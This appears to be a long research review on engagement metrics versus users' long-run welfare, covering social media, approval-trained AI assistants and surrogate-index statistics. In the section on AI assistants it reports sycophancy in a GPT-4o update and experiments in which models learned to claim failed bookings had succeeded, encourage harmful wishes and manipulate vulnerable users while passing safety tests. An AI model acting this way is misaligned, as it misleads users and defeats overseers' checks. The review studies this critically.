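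Leaving entirely seems to help by a similar amount. The brief cites a 2020 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks also gained 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 experiment, an additional five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram raised a related measure by about 0.05. These results are fairly consistent, but they cover only weeks. A harm that takes years to build up might not go away in a month, and someone who left for good might get used to the improvement or gradually lose touch with friends.

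Overuse also doesn't imply that people would be better off without the product. Someone can watch an hour more than she meant to and still be glad the site exists. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. These estimates of value are less trustworthy for people who use a product compulsively, since their willingness to pay may partly reflect the compulsion.

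### The 2026 verdict

In March 2026, a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar allegations. The verdict matters to the argument about metrics because the jury held the companies responsible for a design they had chosen, whereas the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model misreads its users.

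A verdict on liability does not measure the average effect of social media, or how much of the harm came from any one metric or feature. It also does not settle whether social media addiction is a medical disorder. The main American manual of mental disorders includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define the latter. The economists' experiments can't show the effects on children, because the participants were adults with an average age of 34. A company might reasonably conclude from the case that designing for compulsion carries legal risk, but it can't learn from the case which increases in use are compulsive.

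### Retention as a stand-in for welfare

Platforms increasingly judge long-run success by *retention*, meaning whether users come back or keep subscribing after a set time. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift in recommender systems from short-term engagement towards users' long-term experience, and treats return visits as one aspect of that experience. A misleading headline gets the click but may put the reader off returning, so retention can reflect the kind of damage that Bing found when it worsened its search results.

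Companies keep using clicks as a metric because retention responds slowly to changes and is noisy. A single recommendation is only weakly connected to whether someone comes back next month. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical tests last one or two weeks. On social media, a change in ranking may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If that effect builds up along a smooth exponential curve, only about 28% of it will be visible after two weeks. Companies therefore often try to predict retention from faster signals.

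Even a perfect measure of retention can mislead, because retention also rises when people can't stop. Smokers return to nicotine every day, including those who wish they had never started. Return visits would still be good evidence of benefit if people accurately predicted their own use, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. However, participants in Allcott and colleagues' study repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, even after being reminded of their past use. The error was only about 4%, so it would mislead mainly people for whom the product was barely worthwhile. The larger problem is that people who foresee their overuse may still fail to prevent it.

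Other people can also keep a user from leaving. If her friends arrange everything on one app, she may return every day while wishing the whole group would quit. Her retention then shows that staying is better for her than leaving alone, but the whole group might still be better off elsewhere.

The case for retention as a metric is that most people who return to something probably like it. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, most participants thought their smartphones made their lives better, while 19% thought smartphones made their lives worse. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Google's experience also suggests that treating users well can keep them engaged. A platform that ignored departures would miss one of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction.

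How far a company can trust retention therefore depends on the user. The economists estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. A daily visit is decent evidence that someone in the first group finds the product worthwhile, but much weaker evidence for someone in the second. Yet both visits count equally towards retention, and if the company measures time spent, the heavier user counts for more. Sigerson and colleagues expect that developers who adjust chatbots may have the same difficulty predicting long-run use from short tests. If a chatbot does keep its users, there will be the same doubt about why they return.

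## Immediate approval and lasting benefit in AI assistants

Developers train AI assistants partly on approval that people give within seconds or minutes of reading an answer. Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for focusing on what users prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to what happens to them afterwards. Developers who train this way assume that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. Denton and colleagues think this assumption often fails and that such training makes later harms worse, though they don't claim it is the only cause.

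Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual difficulty of measuring delayed effects also shapes training. Developers get ratings after every conversation but rarely find out whether their assistant's advice repaired a friendship.

The argument that training on approval harms users assumes that the training changes how the model behaves, that users like the changed behaviour, and that the behaviour leaves them worse off later than they would otherwise have been. Most studies test only one of these assumptions, and some of the best-known results on later harm come from studies that test none of them.

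### Whether the metric changes the model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users or praised them without good reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

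OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately.

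The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its tests before launch measured it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

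The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can weaken the main signal too much when combined. In it, the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while an approval signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If a second change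 moves another 20% of the weight to approval, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training will start to favour it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will get good ratings whether or not it has become more useful.

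In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This explains only part of the problem. A few testers had sensed the sycophancy before launch, and OpenAI recognised it within three days, so nobody needed a long study to see it. The ratings left out honesty, and OpenAI had no other measure of sycophancy to compare them with. In its second account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

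The episode is good evidence that a model can score well on a developer's metrics and still be rejected later by that developer. It is weaker evidence that the new signal from user ratings was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account describes an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated user ratings in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

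| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Silence about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | The user's pleasure in the act | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

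The model had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, except in some of the conversations about harmful acts. It learned the new behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

Such a change could easily look like progress in an A/B test. If approval rises from 50% to 90% among 2% of users and stays the same among the rest, the average rises by 0.8 percentage points. The usual safety tests may not reveal the harm either. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. Using another model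 to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments give clear evidence of a link between the metric and the model's behavior because the researchers controlled the feedback, but they also wrote that feedback themselves. They concede that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and argue only that a small minority might rate this way. They also had a language model write the descriptions that showed which users were vulnerable, and these may be more obvious than the clues in real conversations. The booking case depends least on such assumptions, since anyone who can't see that a booking has failed may thank the assistant anyway.

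A test at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, points to a smaller effect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly picked ones would have, so the reward model didn't discourage the behaviour or encourage it much. Choosing among 32 answers affects behaviour less than a full training run, and the requests were artificial. Still, the comparison suggests that the effect of training on approval depends heavily on which approval developers collect and what they combine it with.

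### Whether users like the behaviour

Training on users' ratings would remove flattery if users disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how common sycophancy is and how people respond to it. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These results establish that sycophancy is widespread, but not that approval ratings produced it. Models could also learn agreeableness from their initial training text or from examples of polite assistance.

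Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In one of these two, the researchers also told participants that the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that mostly took their side or one that did not. The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies on participants' answers afterwards, in points on a seven-point scale.

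| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise but earned better ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence. Participants often called the sycophantic model objective or fair.

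Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. People may therefore have been marking down the criticism rather than rewarding the flattery, and a tactful reply that raised the other person's view might have done better than either. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those who refused to apologise may have been right. The experiments also measured judgements and intentions straight after a single exchange. They strongly support the claim that users like sycophancy, but only suggest what might happen to their relationships later.

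In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose among response styles. A majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. A company that asks users which answer they prefer may therefore be measuring whether they felt understood, which has some value but isn't the same as whether the advice was good.

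Sharma and colleagues looked for the same preference outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads a person to false beliefs about the world, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions against their values. A single transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so the researchers mostly used a model to judge whether it could have. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

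Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got a thumbs-up much less often than average, while those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still got one more often than average.

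Later ratings can therefore reflect harms that users regret but, as with value capture, may miss harms that change how users judge. The low ratings for regretted messages are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often relied on a statement of regret to identify harm.

Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who ask an assistant to settle a quarrel might have rated any attentive reply highly, including one that helped them think the quarrel through. The gap in ratings held within every subject area the researchers checked, which makes some explanations of this sort less likely, but the people who rated their conversations were also self-selected.

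### Advice and other people

To learn whether users end up worse off, researchers have to follow them after the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) followed people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, Luettgau's participants reported following the AI's advice. Anderson and colleagues cite the Luettgau study as showing that users' well-being did not improve.

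Advice that fails to improve well-being isn't necessarily harmful. Good advice from a friend might not change a well-being score either, and a survey would detect little of the benefit of advice that prevents a mistake. People also don't follow a chatbot whatever it says. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Still, people can act on advice that does nothing for them, which is a concern for anyone who treats uptake as a sign of benefit.

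Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy itself, which makes their work the most direct evidence on later harm. Their five studies included 3,075 participants, and one ran for three weeks with a sample that matched the American population. By the end of those three weeks, people who had used sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. The relationships themselves may not have changed, but a friend who disagrees or has troubles of her own may compare badly with an assistant that always takes one's side. Only a longer study could show whether this dissatisfaction leads people to see less of their friends.

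In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

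Over two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI. The standard deviation measures how widely participants' loneliness scores varied before the experiment. A fall of 0.10 would take a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16, equivalent to a fall to about the 44th percentile.

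Both effects are small and uncertain. The reported p-values imply margins of error of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first effect and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, so the effect may not have grown. The abstaining group also said they were still using AI less at the later date, so the effect may not have outlasted the change in habits, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

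The 14-day group met more people in person and felt more supported, with no significant change in working time. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or taking a question to a colleague. But 42% of those who wrote about their social lives reported little or no change. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not fall more among those who spent more time on ChatGPT each day.

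Participants knew whether they were abstaining, and full compliance earned $80 in one group and under $6 in the other, so expectations may have influenced their answers. About 14% of the abstainers and 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the intervention ended. Adjusting for these dropouts gave similar estimates but can't rule out differences that the researchers didn't measure. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most.

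Most importantly, the study compares using AI with not using it. Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to roast a chicken and gets a correct, brief answer with no flattery. She then has no reason to call her mother and ask. An assistant trained on a different metric would have had the same effect, unless it had declined to answer or suggested the call.

Other evidence suggests that AI companions can benefit users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports the effect stated in its title. Denton and colleagues, who are critical of current training, acknowledge that companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate circle of friends, and that rehearsing a hard conversation with an AI can give someone the confidence to have it. They say the long-run emotional effects can be good or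 bad.

These findings can be consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues. A companion may comfort someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, while an assistant replaces small exchanges for someone who has people to ask. The effect depends partly on what each person would otherwise have done. A housebound widower who talks to a companion every evening may be losing very little human contact, and we can't learn whether he would be better off without it from a study of office workers who give up ChatGPT.

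### Skills

Learning is easier to study than loneliness, because researchers can test people without the assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practise, reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and had not finished the task significantly faster. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical developer from the AI group scored below roughly 77% of the group without AI. The sample was small, so the margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size.

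Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, estimates the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through difficulty.

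The same review describes an experiment with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. The group given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Gains were largest among people who used the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was taken away. Shen and Tamkin similarly found that developers who delegated the work learned least.

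Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked for explanations and would have learned more anyway. The results therefore don't establish that explanations help or that finished answers hurt. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study gives firmer evidence that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do without it. A tutoring company that tracked only assisted scores would likewise overestimate how well its students would do alone.

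Most of these tests came soon after the task. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains, followed by a gradual loss of expertise. That study is more relevant to lasting benefit because it ran for longer and took place in a profession where someone has to notice the AI's mistakes.

Losing a skill isn't always a loss of welfare. Sharma and colleagues don't count a navigator as disempowered if she can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite positioning. A developer who will always have AI available might reasonably say the same about not knowing the details of a programming library. The argument is weaker when she needs the skill to check the AI's work, and weaker still for a pupil, who doesn't yet know which skills she will need.

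None of these experiments changed how developers had trained the assistant. Liu argues that current systems are short-sighted because developers optimize them for instant and complete answers. Plausibly, a user who wants to finish her homework will rate a full solution above a hint, and training on her ratings will then produce more full solutions. But a model could also give full solutions because the user asked for them, as it would under almost any training that rewards following instructions.

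### What the studies varied

The results fit together less neatly than the three links suggest, because the studies changed different things.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The feedback used in training | The model's behaviour with simulated users |
| Cheng and colleagues | How far the model took the user's side | Ratings and intentions, straight afterwards |
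| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing, in the study of rated conversations | Users' ratings |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The model's style of response | Advice-seeking and satisfaction with other people, over three weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether people used AI | Loneliness, up to two weeks after the intervention |
| Shen and Tamkin | Whether people used AI | A later test without AI |
| Liu | Whether people had AI help | Performance and persistence without AI |

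Only Williams and colleagues changed the metric, and their users were simulated. The studies of loneliness and skill varied whether people used AI at all. Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches, since they exposed real people to a behaviour known to win approval and followed them for weeks. But they did not produce that behaviour by training on approval, so their experiment doesn't show how much of it such training creates.

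That quantity matters because experiments tend to compare extremes. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic model lowered people's willingness to make amends by 0.49 points compared with a critical one. Suppose that training on approval accounts for a fifth of the difference between the two models, and that effects are proportional. The metric would then cause a drop of about 0.1 points. If it accounts for nearly all of the difference, the drop would be almost the full 0.49 points. It is unclear from the evidence which estimate is more accurate, and the contrast between the GPT-4o episode and the reward model at Anthropic suggests that the answer varies between developers.

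Each link could also hold for a different behaviour. Training on approval might mainly make models flatter people, while people lose skills mainly because models give complete answers, and spend less time with others mainly because models are convenient. There would then be good evidence for every link, but reducing the weight on approval would do little to prevent the loss of skill or company.

### An experiment on the metric itself

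A direct test would train two versions of the same model with the same data, safety rules and amount of computing, changing only the reward. One version would learn from users' immediate ratings, and the other from a later measure, such as what users think of the same advice some weeks later. The researchers would check that the two versions were about equally accurate, since otherwise users of the weaker one might do worse because it made more mistakes.

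They would then randomly assign people, rather than single conversations, to one version for a year without saying which. A third group would agree to go without an assistant, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, though probably for a shorter time. Researchers would record immediate ratings, but also loneliness, time spent with other people, how quarrels turned out, and performance without AI on tasks participants normally do with it. Reports from a friend or partner could reveal changes the user had not noticed, such as a false belief or a shorter temper. The analysis would include everyone assigned, even those who stopped using the assistant.

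At the end of the year, all the AI users would switch to the same model for a month, as in the post-period of Google's advertising experiments. If those who had used the approval-trained version still gave up sooner than the others on hard problems during that month, that version would have had a lasting effect on them.

The main obstacle is sample size. With a standard design that has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10, like the first one Zhao and colleagues found, needs about 1,570 people per group. If the metric is responsible for only a fifth of that effect, *d* is 0.02 and each group needs about 39,000 people, before allowing for dropouts. Few universities could pay for such a study. OpenAI, which reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, could run it with a tiny fraction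 of them.

Assigning people to an assistant that might harm them raises an ethical objection. But many of them already use assistants trained partly on approval, so being assigned to one would be close to their ordinary use. Participants would still need to consent, and an independent board should be able to stop the study early. Participants would also use other companies' assistants, which would reduce the difference between the groups, so researchers would need to record that use.

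Suppose that after a few months, users of the approval-trained version are 0.12 standard deviations lonelier than people without AI, and users of the other version are 0.10 lonelier. Changing the metric would then have removed only 0.02 of the 0.12. A developer would have to either reduce the rest by changing what the assistant is for, for example by having it suggest a colleague who knows the answer, or accept the remaining loneliness in return for the help the assistant gives. If users of the other version were no lonelier than people without AI, changing the metric would be enough.

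## Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run measures

A company that ships hundreds of changes a year can't run a year-long experiment on each one. It can instead choose early metrics for how well they predict the later outcome, and use the few long experiments it does run to check the predictions. This is the most developed way of reconciling short-term metrics with long-run outcomes, and much of the theory comes from medicine.

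### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A *surrogate* is an early outcome that researchers use to infer a treatment's effect on a later one. In trials of AIDS drugs, for example, doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood long before they can compare death rates. A surgeon might measure how much an operation shrinks a tumour, find out how tumour size relates to life expectancy, and combine the two to estimate how much longer patients will live.

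In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition, now known as *Prentice's criterion*, for using a surrogate to judge a treatment's effect on a later outcome. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the later outcome must not depend on which treatment they had. If an operation helps only by shrinking tumours, people left with a two-centimetre tumour should live equally long on average whether or not they had surgery. If those who had surgery die sooner, perhaps from complications, tumour size is not a valid surrogate for this operation, even if it predicts death well in general.

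The heart drugs encainide and flecainide failed in this way. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed them to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed those beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A steady heartbeat is much less reassuring when a drug produces it than when the heart has recovered.

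The evidence is often less clear. Aducanumab received accelerated approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaque, although two late-stage trials gave conflicting results on how patients fared, as Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*. Refusing to use surrogates has drawbacks too. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, cite evidence from cancer research that scientists favour treatments they can evaluate early, so a disease without a good early measure may attract less work.

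### The surrogate index

Economists have used surrogates in the same way. To estimate how smaller classes affect adult earnings, they multiply the effect of class size on test scores by the relationship between test scores and earnings. But smaller classes also seem to raise earnings through social and emotional skills that tests don't fully capture. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines several early outcomes into one prediction, because several measures together are more likely than any single one to capture all the ways a treatment works.

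Suppose the developers of an AI tutor want to know how a new version will affect pupils' exam scores a year from now. After two weeks, they can measure each pupil's score on a quiz taken without help and how many days she practised in the second week.

1. They take the records of past pupils, which include both early measures and the later exam score, and learn to predict the exam score from the early measures. Suppose the best prediction is 10 + 0.6 × quiz score + 2 × days practised. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
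2. They run a two-week randomized test of the new version and calculate the index for every pupil in it.
3. They subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average. The difference is the estimated effect on exam scores.

If pupils with the new version average 65 on the quiz and practise on three days, their index is 10 + 39 + 6 = 55. If the control group averages 60 and practises on four days, its index is 10 + 36 + 8 = 54. The estimated gain is 1 point. It would have been 3 points if the index had used only the quiz, at the same weight.

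In symbols, let *Y* be the later outcome, *S* the early outcomes and *X* anything known about people before the test, such as their age. Then:

- surrogate index: *h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], the average later outcome in the past data among people with those early outcomes and characteristics
- estimated long-run effect = average of *h* in the treated group − average of *h* in the control group

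The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions.

*Unconfoundedness* means that the two groups in the short test differ only by chance before the treatment starts. Random assignment takes care of this.

*Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early outcomes. It can fail because the treatment affects the long-run outcome in a way that none of the early measures picks up. Pupils might get used to checking every step with the tutor, which does little harm in a short quiz but a lot in a three-hour exam. It can also fail because a hidden cause affects both the early measures and the long-run outcome. As with daily log-ins to the Spanish-learning app, some of the 2 points per day in the index reflects motivation, so an extra day of practice prompted by a reminder will probably add less than 2 points.

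*Comparability* means that early and later outcomes are related in the same way in the past data as in the new test. If the past pupils did their homework without AI, a quiz score of 65 may have been a better sign of lasting knowledge then than it is now.

Researchers cannot test these assumptions together with the data the method uses, because no dataset contains both the treatment and the later outcome. Athey and colleagues offer a partial check, which is to compare the index's predictions for the second year with the actual outcomes once they are known. If the two agree, researchers can put more trust in the predictions for the ninth year. Athey and colleagues also derive limits on the size of the error, which shrink as the early outcomes predict the later one more closely.

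### How well it has done against long trials

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a randomized trial of job training and job-search help for unemployed Californians in the late 1980s. In Riverside, where the programme worked best, an index built from employment in the first six quarters very accurately predicted the effect on employment over nine years. Averaging employment rates as they came in would have taken more than six years to reach that accuracy. Estimates based on employment in any single quarter were badly biased, because the effect rose and fell over time.

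The Riverside index also correctly predicted small effects in Los Angeles and moderate ones in Alameda and San Diego. This is good evidence, but the case was an easy one because the early and later outcomes were both employment. The economists say it is an open question whether test scores and other childhood measures could predict adult earnings equally well.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test using nine randomized trials that had followed people in poorer countries for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, deworming tablets and psychotherapy. For each trial, they hid the later outcomes, estimated the effects with a surrogate index, and compared the estimates with the effects the trial had measured. Bernard (2020) had begun this test in an earlier paper of the same title.

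Bernard and colleagues found that the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Every method they tried for building it, from simple regressions to machine learning, produced underestimates. They attribute this to missing surrogates and errors in the prediction model. They found some signs that the error was smaller for simpler treatments, but no clear evidence on whether it grew with the length of time predicted.

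They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. This helps a charity decide whether a programme is worth funding, but it is less reassuring to someone looking for slow harm. If the index misses some of the routes by which a treatment works, it can miss part of a harm as well as part of a benefit, and a harmful change will then look milder than it is.

Bernard and colleagues also did not find that the error depended on how accurately the index predicted later outcomes in the observational data. A company can therefore have an index that predicts very well which users will stay, but still get a wrong estimate of how a new feature affects whether they stay.

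The index gives steadier estimates because it removes random variation that arises after the early measurements. In the nine trials, its standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to chance, were on average 52% of the size of those from the long-run outcomes. Whether this justifies a bias of 0.05 standard deviations depends on the size of the experiment. If we apply these averages to a trial with two equal groups, the index is closer to the truth on average than an estimate from the long-run outcomes when the trial has fewer than about 1,170 people. In a test on a million users, the standard error from the long-run outcomes is only about 0.002 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.05 would be 25 times as large. The added precision is therefore much more useful to a small trial than to a large platform, which mainly gains speed.

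*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows that an invalid surrogate can be badly misleading and hard to detect. It reanalyses an American job-training experiment with 445 participants, deliberately using earnings in 1975 as a surrogate for earnings in 1978. The programme began after 1975, so it can't have changed that year's earnings. Even when 1978 earnings were available for a fifth of the participants, the surrogate index missed 92% of the programme's $1,794 effect, and its confidence intervals contained the true figure only 5.2% of the time. A diagnostic test for invalid surrogates detected the problem in only about 15% of cases. The paper argues that in small samples people have to choose surrogates using knowledge of the subject, since anyone who knew the dates would have rejected this one.

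### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen on a streaming service. The figures below are invented but follow the paper's description. Of 1,000 subscribers, 900 would never leave and 100 are at risk of leaving. A new feature appeals to the first group and annoys the second.

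| | 900 who never leave | 100 at risk | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in minutes of use per day | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |
| Retention without the feature | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| Retention with the feature | 100% | 40% | 94% |

Suppose a subscription service adds a feature that raises average use by 8.5 minutes a day but leads 20 more subscribers to leave, lowering retention by 2 percentage points. The company could not have predicted this from past data, because people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing, so heavy use and retention have always gone together. If each extra 10 minutes of daily use went with 2 percentage points more retention in the past, the company would have expected the feature to raise retention by 1.7 points.

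A larger test would not help, because the average increase in use is real. The company could avoid the mistake by estimating the effect separately for people at risk, but only if it could identify them before the test, for example by a recent drop in viewing. Even without a reversal, the hidden influence of free time makes the index too optimistic. Bibaut and colleagues consider this kind of confounding exceedingly common.

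The index tended to understate benefits in the development trials, but it will probably overstate them on a subscription service. A company therefore can't correct for the bias by applying a standard discount to every estimate, and it can't assume that its own estimates are cautious.

### Learning from past experiments

Large companies, unlike most economists, have a store of past experiments that recorded both early and later outcomes. In each experiment, random assignment gave the treated and control groups about the same mix of busy and idle people. So if the experiments that increased use also tended to increase retention, free time can't explain the pattern, except through chance differences between the groups. Bibaut and colleagues compare past experiments in this way to estimate how use affects retention.

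Those chance differences matter because most product changes have tiny effects. If one test's treated group happens to include more people with free time, it will show both higher use and higher retention, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues explain that if an analyst randomly reshuffles which users count as treated, so that no test has any real effect, the two metrics will still be strongly related across tests. Bibaut and colleagues address this by randomly splitting each test's users into two parts, which share the treatment's effect but not the chance differences, and comparing the change in use in one part with the change in retention in the other.

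This deals with confounding, but it assumes, roughly, that extra use affects retention in the same way for people whose use responds differently to a change. That is false in the streaming example, where extra use has no effect on retention for the 900 and a large effect for the 100. A company could apply the method correctly and still launch the harmful feature.

Other researchers use past experiments to choose a proxy directly. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), the quality of a proxy is the correlation between the effect a team measures on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term metric. It equals

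- quality = *c* / √(1 + *v*)

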